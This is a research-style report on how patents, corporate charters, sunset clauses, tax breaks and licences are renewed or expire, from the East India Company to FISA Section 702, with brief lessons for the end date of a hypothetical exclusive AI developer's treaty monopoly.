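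The drug industry denies that these patents are a trick. BIO, an American biotechnology lobby, argues that the Patent Office holds drugs to the same legal standards as other technologies and does not grant patents for trivial changes. *Impact of evergreening on patients and health insurance* reports that companies also say a new version can make patients more likely to take their medicine. A pill taken once a day instead of three times may be a real improvement. But patent examiners ask whether an invention is new and not obvious, and a change can pass that test without helping patients much.

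The new patent may also leave the old product open to competition. I-MAK, a group that campaigns against what it sees as excessive patenting, objects to Pfizer's patents on a controlled-release version of Lyrica. The patents ran for another 20 years, whereas the original drug was due to go off patent at the end of 2018. But patents on controlled release would not by themselves stop anyone from copying the original capsule. How much buyers lose then depends on how many patients the company can move to the new version.

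There is some evidence that companies succeed at this. *Patented Drug Extension Strategies on Healthcare Spending*, by Nathalie Vernaz and colleagues, examined pharmacy invoices from one Swiss canton and found that evergreening had helped manufacturers keep their market share and had raised healthcare costs. Results from a single canton in 2013 are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

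### Europe's conditional years

The European Union is about to make some of its extra protection conditional. In December 2025 the Council of the EU announced, in *‘Pharma package’* (2025), that it and the European Parliament had agreed on new rules for medicines. These rules set a minimum period of protection that runs alongside any patent. For eight years after approval, competitors cannot rely on the original company's trial data (*data protection*). During the *market protection* that follows, they may prepare a generic but not sell it.

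At present, a new drug gets eight years of data protection and two of market protection, with a possible third. Under the reform, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Pharma Package* (2025), it would get eight years of data protection and one of market protection, and could earn two more years. The minimum total would therefore fall from ten years to nine, while the maximum would stay at eleven.

According to Fierce Pharma's *European legislators reach agreement on sweeping overhaul to pharma policies*, a drug can earn an extra year either by meeting an unmet medical need or by containing a new active substance and satisfying certain conditions on clinical trials. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Europe closer to formalising new pharma package* instead describes the test as meeting two of three conditions. In both versions, the company has to do something in return for the extra year, whereas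 Gershwin's heirs did not have to do anything for their extension.

Companies will presumably arrange their work to meet the conditions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) already expects that the order in which a company seeks approval for additional uses of a drug will matter more for getting the longest protection. If this leads companies to test drugs for neglected diseases sooner, the conditions will have worked, but companies could also hold back a use they already know about until it brings the most extra time.

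The reform would also give the developer of a priority antibiotic a voucher for one more year of data protection, which it could use on a different drug, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *EU Council Publishes Final 2026 Pharma Package* (2026). Doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly, so an extra year on the antibiotic itself might be worth little. People who need the other drug would in effect pay for the reward. To limit the cost, the rules exclude products with more than €490 million in sales over the previous four years.

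These terms were still provisional in the spring. Final adoption is expected this autumn, and the rules will apply 24 months later. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) dates the start of preparations to June 2016. Watt's 17-year extension took three months. The comparison is a little unfair because the package covers far more than exclusivity, but cutting a year from everyone's basic protection was plainly harder than extending one man's patent.

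### When the Bell patents ran out

Alexander Graham Bell's two basic telephone patents expired on schedule in 1893 and 1894, although they protected one of the most valuable monopolies in the United States. Many independent telephone companies soon opened, often in small towns and farming areas that the Bell company had neglected. The company's head start and large network kept it dominant, but it now had to compete for customers.

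The company also owned a newer patent on a transmitter, granted shortly before the original patents ran out. It might have extended the company's exclusivity, as a new patent on an old drug can, but it did not keep the independents out.

By then the Patent Office had no power to extend a patent like Bell's, so the company would have needed a special act of Congress, and Congress passed none. Watt had also needed a special act, and he got one. Opposition probably explains part of the difference. Watt's main known opponent withdrew, whereas a great many people were waiting for Bell's patents to end so they could start telephone companies.

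How firm an end date is depends on how hard it is to change. If member states could extend MAGIC's exclusive right by the same vote that sets its annual budget, nobody could rely on the end date. If an extension needed every member's consent, a single state could block it, even when ending the monopoly would be dangerous. Supporters and opponents of an extension might also be more evenly matched than they were for copyright, because the AI companies that MAGIC shut out would have the money and the motive to oppose it.

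The drafters would also have to decide what the right covers. Suppose a treaty gave MAGIC ten years of exclusivity over each system it developed, and MAGIC released a new one every year. Each system would open to competitors after ten years, but MAGIC would still have the newest ones to itself. If the treaty instead set one ten-year period for all training above the compute threshold, releasing a new system would not extend MAGIC's exclusivity.

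## What happened when company and bank charters came up for renewal?

Watt had to ask Parliament to extend his patent beyond an end date it had meant to be final. But chartered companies held monopolies with renewable terms, so they expected to negotiate.

Four such holders have long and well-documented histories. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) and the English East India Company each had the sole right among their own countrymen to trade with Asia. The Bank of England, then a private company, gained a monopoly of large-scale banking in England. The First and Second Banks of the United States, counted here as one case, had weaker privileges. State-chartered banks competed with them, but only the national bank had branches across the country.

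The American charters expired on their end dates, but the Bank of England and the English East India Company could continue past theirs unless Parliament acted. As Broz and Grossman explain in *Paying for privilege* (2004), the date in the Bank's charter was only the first on which Parliament could close it. To do so, Parliament had to give a year's notice and repay what the government had borrowed. The East India Company had a similar arrangement from 1709, with three years' notice.

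| Holder and year | New end date | What the state got | Scope of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 1602 (first charter) | 1623 | One company to use against Spain and Portugal | All Dutch trade with Asia |
| VOC, 1622–23 | 21 years later | Not known | No change |
| VOC, 1647 | 1672 | 1.5 million guilders | No change |
| English company, 1709 | At least 18 years later | £1.2 million loan, interest-free | All British trade with Asia |
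| English company, 1730 | 1769 | £200,000 and lower interest on old loans | No change |
| English company, 1744 | 1780 | £1 million loan at 3% | No change |
| English company, 1781 | 1791 | £400,000 (partly unpaid) and a share of high dividends | No change |
| English company, 1793 | 1813 | £500,000 a year (mostly unpaid) | Must carry some goods for British manufacturers |
| English company, 1813 | 1833 | Confirmation that the Crown ruled the Company's territories | Loses the India monopoly, keeps China |
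| English company, 1833 | 1853 | Full authority over the Company | Loses the China monopoly and stops trading |
| Bank of England, 1694 (first charter) | 1705 | £1.2 million loan at 8% | May run a bank, but has no monopoly |
| Bank of England, 1697 | 1710 | About £1 million of new capital, mostly in government debt | Parliament will allow no other chartered bank |
| Bank of England, 1708 | 1732 | £400,000 loan, interest-free | No other bank may have more than six partners |
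| Bank of England, 1713 | 1742 | Help with £1.2 million of short-term debt | No change |
| Bank of England, 1742 | 1764 | £1.6 million loan, interest-free | No change |
| Bank of England, 1764 | 1786 | £110,000 and a £1 million loan at 3% | No change |
| Bank of England, 1781 | 1812 | £2 million loan at 3% | No change |
| Bank of England, 1800 | 1833 | £3 million loan, interest-free for six years | No change |
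| Bank of England, 1833 | 1855 | No new loan; the state repays a quarter of its debt | Large deposit banks may open in London |
| Bank of England, 1844 | 1855 | No new loan | Keeps its monopoly on issuing notes |
| First US Bank, 1791 (first charter) | 1811 | A fifth of the shares | The only national bank |
| First US Bank, 1811 | Congress refuses | – | – |
| Second US Bank, 1816 (first charter) | 1836 | A currency it could regulate | The only national bank |
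| Second US Bank, 1832 | President vetoes | – | – |

### Paying for more time

The Dutch government created the VOC in 1602 by pushing six companies to merge, because their rivalry was driving down profits and a single company would be more useful in wartime. According to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, towns and provinces used later renewals to bargain for privileges, such as seats for extra directors, in return for their support. During wars, the States General, the assembly that granted the charter, sometimes asked for money or naval help. About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* reports a payment of 1.5 million guilders for the 1647 renewal, but prices for the other Dutch renewals are harder to find.

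The VOC's first charter also said investors would get their capital back in 1612, along with the profits, but the directors kept the capital and the States General supported them. When shareholders complained at the renewal of 1622–23, they got slightly more say in the company, but the monopoly continued for another 21 years. No later renewal ended it either. A war with Britain that began in 1780 ruined the VOC's credit, the state took over the company in 1796 after the French invasion, and the charter ended on 1 January 1800.

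In England, monarchs at first sold the same monopoly more than once. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, describes how James I and Charles I licensed rivals to trade in the East India Company's territory. James, who was also king of Scotland, chartered a Scottish East India Company in 1617, and the English company had to help buy it out. Charles held £10,000 of stock in another rival. In 1641 he made the English company lend him its pepper, worth £63,283, and it never fully recovered the loan.

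A more serious challenge came in 1697, when William III needed money for a war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000 at 4%. A group of rivals offered £2 million at 8% if they got the monopoly. The government accepted the higher rate to get the larger loan, which equalled about 60% of a year's tax revenue. The rivals also had friends among the Whigs, the party then in favour. The old Company recovered its position only by merging with the rivals' new company.

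In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool tried something similar. They proposed a company that would license other traders for a fee, and offered to take over the government's £3.2 million debt to the existing Company at a lower interest rate. The Commons rejected the plan by 223 votes to 138. The Company still had to pay £200,000 and accept less interest on the debt in return for renewal, and the rival bid probably raised that price.

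### What brought a renewal forward

Broz and Grossman treat each of the Bank of England's charters as an incomplete contract, one that cannot provide for everything that might happen. In 1694 neither the government nor the Bank knew when the next war would come or how profitable the Bank would be. Renewals let them renegotiate. The government could threaten to close the Bank unless it lent more money or gave up some of its profits.

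The Bank of England used its first two charter renewals to widen its exclusive right and protect itself from competitors that nobody had foreseen. Parliament chartered a rival Land Bank in 1695, and at the 1697 renewal the Bank obtained a promise that Parliament would allow no other banks. Private banks then became a problem, and in 1708 the Bank obtained a rule barring other banks from having more than six partners.

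The threat to close the Bank had limits, because the government would then have to repay its debt and find another lender. Investors in any replacement might demand higher interest in case Parliament closed that too. Each new loan also increased the sum the government would have to repay before it could end the monopoly.

Broz and Grossman tested their account on the 151 years from 1694 to 1844, asking what made a new charter more likely in a given year. The average chance was about 6%. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a change in circumstances multiplies that chance. For each percentage point that the government's deficit rose as a share of its revenue and spending added together, a new charter became about 7% more likely.

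Britain was at war for 70 of those years, and the average wartime deficit was about ten points larger than the average for the whole period. Broz and Grossman conclude that the larger deficits made renewal 50% more likely. Their figures imply that renewal became about twice as likely, because the ratio they calculate, 0.497, means that renewal was about half as likely in an average year as in a war year.

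A 1% rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year also made a new charter about 13% more likely. Broz and Grossman argue that the government asked for more when it saw that the monopoly was worth more than it had thought. But investors may also have bought shares because they expected a renewal. The pattern also isn't entirely clear, since the average share price fell somewhat in the years before a renewal and rose afterwards.

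Government deficits help explain why some renewals came so early. The Bank of England's charter had 19 years left when it was renewed in 1713 and 12 when it was renewed in 1800. Deficits grew much more before renewals that came over ten years early than before those that came within two years of the end date. The East India Company's monopoly still had 25 years left when it was renewed in 1744, but Britain was at war and wanted £1 million. A government that needs money for a war can't wait for a charter to run out, and extending a monopoly costs it nothing at the time, though people who buy the company's tea or borrow from the bank pay later.

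Loans were a convenient way to pay for a charter. The government dealt with one lender instead of many, and it owed interest but didn't have to repay the principal unless it wanted to end the charter. Shareholders who wanted their money back could sell their shares. Part of the monopoly's price was hidden in the interest rate, so it was hard to tell whether the public was getting a good deal.

Parliament debated renewing the Bank of England's charter in 1781. The prime minister, Lord North, wanted to borrow £2 million from the Bank at 3% for three years to pay off expensive navy debt from the American war. In return, the Bank's charter, which had five years left, would be extended by 26 years. North put the benefit to the public at £300,000 to £500,000. George Savile, a member for Yorkshire, replied that "the public had an estate to sell" and should ask what it was worth. He thought the government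 was giving up several million pounds of monopoly profits for "the paltry sum of £150,000". The loan would save the government that amount over three years if it would otherwise have borrowed at 5.5%. Savile also thought Parliament could get better terms after the war. The Commons passed the renewal by 109 votes to 30.

Savile's figure leaves out any other value the Bank had to the state. In *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, O'Brien and Palma (2023) argue that the Bank's credit helped Britain become the dominant power in the international economy. But Parliament might have got the same credit in return for a smaller monopoly, and nobody tested this by putting the charter out to tender.

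Broz and Grossman's study models only the timing of renewals, not the size of the loans, their interest rates or the length of each new term, so it doesn't settle how good the bargain was. Nine renewals are also a small sample, and the model fits the one in 1833 badly. By then the government could borrow by selling bonds to the public, and Parliament was more interested in the Bank's effect on the currency. The evidence that wars brought renewals forward is fairly good for the eighteenth century and weak after 1800.

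### How the East India Company lost its trade but kept its charter

By 1793 the East India Company's opponents included manufacturers in Manchester, who wanted to export cotton goods to India more cheaply, and merchants in Liverpool, who wanted the goods to leave from their port. Henry Dundas, who negotiated for the government, gave them a small concession. The Company would keep its monopoly for 20 years but would have to set aside at least 3,000 tons of shipping a year for British manufactures. War with France was approaching, and the government needed the Company's help to defend India. The Company also had 69 members of parliament on its side, half of them supporters of the government.

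The opposition was much stronger by 1813. Manufacturing had grown, and towns and trading interests sent Parliament 130 petitions for open trade. Lord Melville, one of the ministers who supervised the Company, argued that if private merchants could trade more cheaply, it was unjust to exclude them, and if the Company was as efficient as it claimed, it could survive without the monopoly.

The Company was also unlucky. In April 1812, 57% of its 89 members of parliament supported the government of Spencer Perceval. A month later an assassin killed Perceval, and after the next election only 28% of its 87 members supported the new government. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants but kept the China trade closed to them for another 20 years.

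Bogart thinks taxes help explain the difference. Duties on the Company's goods other than tea, most of which came from India, fell from 4% of government revenue in 1790 to 0.2% in 1810. Over the same period, duties on tea, which came from China, rose from about 2% to 4.5%. The same Parliament heard the same petitioners on both trades and opened only the one that no longer brought in much revenue. This comparison is better evidence that revenue mattered than the opening of the India trade alone, though the manufacturers may also have cared more about India.

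Revenue protected the China monopoly only until 1833, when Parliament abolished it and took away the Company's right to trade at all. Eyles, in *Abolition of the East India Company's monopoly, 1833*, attributes the decision mainly to free traders in the ports outside London and the industrial towns. Eyles thinks they never really understood the China trade, but they were numerous and loud. According to The Victorian Web, their success encouraged the growing private trade in opium smuggled into China.

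The Company itself survived. According to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, Parliament let it go on governing its Indian territories but took more control over how it governed them. When the charter came up for renewal again in 1853, the Company had no trading monopoly left to renew. Parliament had ended the monopoly in parts, without deciding what should replace the Company.

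### Why both American banks lost

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, based his plan for a national bank on the Bank of England's charter. The House approved the plan in February 1791 by 39 votes to 20, according to Econlib's *Bank Controversies*. According to Hill's *The First Bank of the United States*, the shareholders asked for a renewal in 1808, three years before the charter ran out. Albert Gallatin, then Treasury secretary, recommended renewal in 1809, but Congress put off a serious debate until January 1811. The House then voted against renewal by one vote. In February the Senate tied 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against the Bank.

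Some opponents had objected since 1791 that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank. They also disliked the bank's many foreign shareholders. State banks objected because the national bank collected their banknotes and could demand gold or silver for them, which forced them to lend less. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the state banks lobbied Congress to reject the charter. They soon benefited. *Bank of the United States* reports that their number rose from 117 in 1811 to 143 in 1812.

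President James Madison had opposed the Bank's original charter but now wanted to renew it because the Bank had worked well. Congress was voting in peacetime, and it rejected renewal despite his support and the government's need for a lender. A year later it declared war on Britain without what the ABA Banking Journal calls the government's primary means of borrowing. The war left public finances so disorganised that in 1816 Congress chartered a Second Bank, also for 20 years, which vLex's *Bank of the United States Acts* describes as an enlarged version of the first. If the first charter had run until 1815, Congress might well have renewed it.

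The Second Bank's supporters also tried to renew early, in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, he began moving federal money to private banks the next year, which gave those banks a reason to want the national bank gone. Jackson's opponents formed the Whig Party in 1834, and the Senate censured him for removing the money. The charter still expired in February 1836, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *National Banks*.

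Both American banks wanted an early decision for their own security. In Britain, early renewals usually came when the government wanted a loan, which the charter holder could offer in exchange for renewal. Jackson also had an easier task because he only had to stop a new charter, whereas a British prime minister who wanted to close the Bank of England would have needed Parliament to give notice and repay the debt.

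### Does renewal favour the holder?

Until 1800 the VOC, the Bank of England and, after its merger, the English East India Company won every renewal. The English company's earlier defeat, in 1697, suggests that the state's need for money helped a charter holder only while the holder was the best source of it. The government needed money then too, but a rival offered four times as much.

A holder could supply defence as well as money. The East India Company failed to pay much of what it promised in 1781 and 1793, but it kept its monopoly, largely because Britain relied on it to defend India. An exclusive AI developer such as MAGIC could gain the same kind of protection without lending money, if its members came to depend on its systems for their defence.

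Opposition mattered most when it came from people who had money and either sat in the legislature or had influence over its members. The terms of a monopoly partly determine whether such people exist. English law prevented large rival banks from forming, so none could oppose the Bank of England's renewals. The First Bank's charter left the states free to create banks, and the number of these banks grew from three to over a hundred before the vote in 1811. But even a complete monopoly can face opposition, because rivals can grow rich in another business. Manchester's manufacturers grew rich in cotton before they helped to open the India trade.

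Four cases can support only a modest version of this argument. Three of them are famous partly because they lasted so long, and historians have written less about companies that lost their charters. Bogart cites a count of 28 chartered companies in foreign trade in England alone between 1555 and 1640, most of them with a monopoly. The renewals of the Bank of England and the East India Company are also not independent tests, because the same Parliament dealt with both during the same wars. Modern sunset clauses and broadcasting licences are a better guide to how often holders win renewal, because many more of them come up for it.

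## How often are sunset clauses renewed?

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. American state legislatures renew the large majority of government agencies that have sunset clauses, though the exact rate depends on what one counts. Most temporary laws in Israel, however, have expired.

### Agencies in Texas and other states

Texas has run its sunset system since 1977. State law sets a date on which an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it, usually for another 12 years. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency first reports on its own performance. The commission's staff then investigate and publish recommendations. The commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and decides what to propose. A bill goes through the legislature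 in the normal way, and if it fails, the agency has up to a year to wind up.

The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of the reviews. It abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work into other agencies, for a total of 96, or 16%.

The Texas Lottery Commission is a recent example of an agency that closed while its work continued. Reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass a bill to keep the agency, but a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

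Many agencies have been reviewed more than once, so the 603 reviews cover fewer than 603 agencies, and even a small risk at each review adds up over several terms. An agency that already existed in 1977 and was reviewed every 12 years would have had about four reviews by now. If each review carried a 7% risk of outright abolition, about a quarter of such agencies would be gone after four reviews. At 16%, about half would be gone. The true shares are probably lower, since an agency that has survived one review is likely to be stronger than average at the next.

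The total also includes reviews of river authorities and agencies created by the Texas constitution, which the legislature cannot abolish through this process. Four of the 13 bodies reviewed in 2024–25 were river authorities, so the Lottery Commission was one of at most nine that the legislature could have let expire. The risk at each review is therefore somewhat higher than 7% for an agency that can expire.

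The reviews also do more than abolish agencies. Since 2001, the legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations. In the two sessions before 2025, the process removed 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals. Guard dog trainers, for example, no longer need one. Such licences are small exclusive rights, and the state ended many of them while keeping the agencies that issued them. The commission benefits from looking effective, so its estimates of money saved deserve some caution, but the number of agencies abolished is easier to check.

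In other states, early reviews closed agencies slightly more often. *Sunset hikes state function* (Plastino, 1982) reports on a survey of state officials by Common Cause, an American campaign group whose president praised the sunset laws. By then, the 35 states with such laws had reviewed about 1,500 agencies since 1976. They had terminated almost one in five, changed one in three, and re-created fewer than half with little or no change.

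The difference from Texas may not mean much. Some of the terminated agencies may have passed their work to others, as the Texas Lottery Commission did. Ten of the 35 states reviewed only regulatory agencies, and a state can more easily do without a small licensing board than a prison service. The oldest of these laws was only about six years old, so most agencies were probably facing their first review. A first round of reviews can remove boards that nobody has needed for years, leaving fewer such boards for the next round.

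On these figures, at least four in five agencies survived a review. Many had to accept changes, which supporters of sunset laws would count as a success, since their aim was to get legislators to look at agencies they had ignored.

### Why most temporary laws in Israel expired

Most of the temporary laws that Bar-Siman-Tov studied in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired, which is the best evidence that legislatures do not renew almost everything. His study, *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018), used several research methods, and he summarises the findings in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49% of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. The share was about the same in the next Knesset (2015 to 2019), which passed 100 temporary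 provisions among its 625 laws, according to Shomrim's *The political turmoil*.

The purposes of these laws help explain why so many ended. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit report that the Knesset has passed temporary laws to deal with one-off events, respond to crises, freeze the legal position for a while, fill a gap until permanent rules are ready, and try out new regulations. There is little reason to renew a law made for a single event once the event is over. A state agency, by contrast, has employees, a budget and people who use its services, and its work is rarely finished when its end date arrives.

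However, a policy can continue after the law behind it expires. For example, the Knesset might pass a temporary law to fill a gap and later replace it with a permanent one. A count of expired laws would therefore overstate how often the government abandoned a policy. The Texas total of 96 has the same problem unless one accounts for the 54 cases in which the work moved elsewhere.

Legislators also use end dates to win votes. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. End dates may win over doubters who would reject a permanent law, or governments may attach them mainly to urgent bills that would have passed anyway. Mickey Rosenthal, a former Labor member of the Knesset, told Shomrim that temporary provisions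 are easier to pass partly because the finance ministry dislikes long-term commitments. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit think it is wrong to use a sunset clause merely to overcome opposition. They found that temporary laws had also helped governments avoid scrutiny by parliament, the press and the courts.

A law that was given a sunset clause to win votes is more likely to be renewed than a temporary law for a single event, because its sponsors wanted it to be permanent and will probably try to extend it.

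Emergency and terrorism laws often have sunset clauses. In 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Parliament renewed or replaced the Act for about 25 years, then passed permanent terrorism powers in 2000. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022), Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze conclude that sunset clauses often fail to limit how long emergency laws last. They studied selected laws on terrorism and COVID-19, so their evidence shows that sunset clauses can fail in this way but doesn't measure how often they do.

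In the foreword to a report by Molloy and colleagues, Philip Norton, a member of the House of Lords, writes that renewal can become routine when few members attend the debate, time is short, and members lack good information about how the law has worked. He also thinks that legislators may examine the original bill less carefully because they expect to review it later. If that review is superficial, the law may get less scrutiny than a permanent one would have had. Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law specify how the review will work, for instance by requiring an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes.

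Australia uses end dates on a much larger scale to clear out old rules. Its Legislation Act 2003 makes nearly all legislative instruments, the detailed rules made under an Act of Parliament, expire after ten years unless the law exempts them or someone defers the date. A later review found that the system worked well overall. Many of these rules are presumably obsolete after ten years, and few people would lobby to save a rule that no longer affects them.

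### What decides a renewal vote

Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws let legislators learn from experience. A legislature may have to act on a new problem before it knows much about it, and an end date lets it decide again with better information. On this view, a law's chance of renewal should depend largely on how well it has worked. This is probably true of some regulatory experiments, but it assumes a more serious review than Norton describes.

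Whether a sunset clause changes the outcome also depends on how many votes a bill needs. Suppose a chamber of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass a bill, as the US Senate usually does. If a permanent programme has 45 supporters, its 55 opponents are too few to repeal it. If the same programme has a sunset clause, it ends because 45 supporters are too few to renew it. The clause changes the outcome whenever the programme has from 41 to 59 supporters. With 60 or more, supporters can renew the programme, and with 40 or fewer, opponents can repeal it even without a sunset clause.

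Political scientists call the members whose votes decide such a question *pivots*. Under a permanent law, the programme's supporters can ignore the pivots as long as nobody has the votes for repeal. Once the law needs renewing, the pivots can demand something in return for their votes. This may be why renewal and reform so often go together, as they do in Texas. A sunset clause makes it harder for a later legislature to keep a law. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, quoted in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, call such clauses "mirror image[s]" of entrenching clauses, which make a law harder to end.

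Pivotal legislators are also more likely to vote to renew a law, even one they think is poor, the worse the consequences of letting it expire. A legislator who dislikes how a prison department is run may still vote to renew it, because the state can't stop running prisons. The same legislator could let the licence for guard dog trainers expire without much worry.

### Tax breaks that keep expiring

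The US Congress has renewed some tax breaks many times. In 1981 it created a credit for companies' research spending, which was set to expire after 1985. It extended the credit repeatedly, sometimes after letting it lapse, and made it permanent in 2015. Some extensions were retroactive, so companies could claim the credit for months when it had not been in force. A count of sunset clauses made during one of those gaps would have recorded the credit as expired, even though Congress later renewed it.

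Rebecca Kysar, a tax law professor, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that legislators can profit from these repeated expiry dates. If a tax credit is worth $10 million a year to a company and expires every two years, the company has $20 million at stake at each renewal and good reason to keep hiring lobbyists and donating to campaigns. It could stop lobbying for the credit if it were permanent. Legislators then gain more from a series of short extensions than from ending the credit or making it permanent. British governments similarly sold new terms to the Bank of England, but those payments went to the state.

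A simpler explanation is that, under Congress's budget rules, estimates of what a tax cut will cost usually stop at its end date, so a temporary cut looks cheaper than a permanent one. Manoj Viswanathan, quoted by Molloy and colleagues, sees many tax sunsets as a way to pass permanent laws with "an ostensible expiration date". The tax cuts President George W. Bush signed in 2001 were due to end after 2010. Their Republican backers attacked the end dates almost immediately, and the House voted to make one part, the repeal of the estate tax, permanent. Congress later made most of the cuts permanent, but the estate tax returned.

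Both explanations predict repeated extensions, so the extensions alone can't show which is right. When Congress made the research credit permanent, it gave up all future chances to collect support in return for renewal. That counts against a strong version of Kysar's argument, although Congress did it only after more than 30 years.

Some American programmes continue past their end dates without renewal. Congress normally passes one law to authorise a programme and another to fund it. If the authorisation expires, Congress can keep the programme running by continuing to fund it. The authorisation for veterans' medical care expired in 1998, but Congress has continued to fund the care.

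### What happened when Section 702 expired

Congress faced a harder choice over Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act than over most tax breaks. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. In 2025 the agencies had about 350,000 targets. They also collect messages between these targets and people in the United States, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

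Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and set a new one each time it renewed the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. Congress changed the law mainly when renewing it. In 2024, it wrote the FBI's own rules for approving searches into the law. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal can't explain the whole drop, because the FBI already had these rules before 2024, but the approaching end date may have encouraged the FBI to tighten them.

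The law was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. The votes in this timeline come from Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* and Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | A court reportedly approves another year of surveillance |
| 20 April | The law is due to expire; Congress postpones the date to 30 April |
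| 29 April | The House votes 235–191 to renew the law until April 2029 |
| 30 April | Congress postpones the date again, to 12 June |
| 5 June | The Senate votes 47–52 against taking up the House bill |
| 11 June | The House rejects another extension, 198–218 |
| 12 June | The law expires |
| 17 March 2027 | The court's approval is expected to run out |

Several groups had enough votes to block a renewal, and they wanted different things. President Trump asked for an 18-month extension with no changes, but conservative Republicans wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) reports that these Republicans withheld their votes until the speaker, Mike Johnson, attached an unrelated measure to the bill. The bill that passed the House would also have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency.

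Democrats' support then collapsed because Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had until then been "on the cusp" of agreeing an extension (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*). Many of those who voted against renewal had supported the law before and might do so again. Congress missed the deadline for the first time in nearly two decades, according to Shutt, in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

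But the surveillance continued, because Congress had provided years earlier that if the law expired, any order or directive already issued under it would remain in force until its own end date. The court that oversees the programme reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March, three months before the law expired. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

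Phone and internet companies said they should not have to bear the legal risk of cooperating after the law expired. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, predicted lawsuits and thought collection might stop for a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) suggests that the companies still had to comply. The law's protection against lawsuits continues for existing directives, and the court can still punish a company that refuses to obey them. In 2008, the same court decided that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

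In November, five months after Congress let the power expire, the agencies were still using it. Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might yet refuse to cooperate.

The rule that let existing orders continue after the law lapsed may have made expiry more likely. Officials had warned for years that a lapse would leave the country open to attack. Once legislators knew that collection could continue for another nine months, they could vote against renewal without expecting an immediate loss of intelligence. Groups that wanted a warrant requirement made this argument before the deadline. In an AI treaty, a clause letting a developer finish training runs already approved could also make expiry more likely.

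A week before the law expired, two Republican senators, including Grassley, also urged the administration to identify the surveillance targets it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap without Congress. A government may therefore have other legal ways to keep a power after its sunset date, although a court might reject them.

By November the debate was about whether to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the only way to renew it in 2026 was to attach the renewal to a larger bill. Some supporters had in mind the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected because legislators would have to accept the surveillance powers or vote against the whole defence budget, without a separate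 vote on warrants. Himes wanted a quick renewal partly because he expected the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702".

Opponents of a quick renewal also thought that delay would help them. Senator Ron Wyden, who has spent years trying to limit the programme, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that a renewal could pass before the end of the year.

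By early December Congress had not renewed the law. If it does nothing before the court's approval runs out in March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or works for one. They could hardly do that for 350,000 people, so the programme would in practice end then, nine months after the date in the sunset clause.

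## How often do incumbents lose licences and franchises at renewal?

American television stations and cable companies have hardly ever lost a licence or franchise at renewal. Most state agencies also survive their sunset reviews, but few of them have a rival hoping to take over their work. Television stations sometimes had rivals, because only one station can use a channel in a given area, and until 1996 anyone qualified could apply for the channel when the holder's licence came up for renewal.

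Holders nearly always won these contests, largely because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, gave stations with a good record a legal advantage called *renewal expectancy*.

### How a Boston station lost its channel

In *Ashbacker Radio v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not choose between two applicants for the same frequency without hearing both. A challenger at renewal could therefore demand a *comparative hearing*, in which the FCC weighed the challenger's promises against the holder's record. Because licences lasted at most three years, a holder could face a challenger at least that often.

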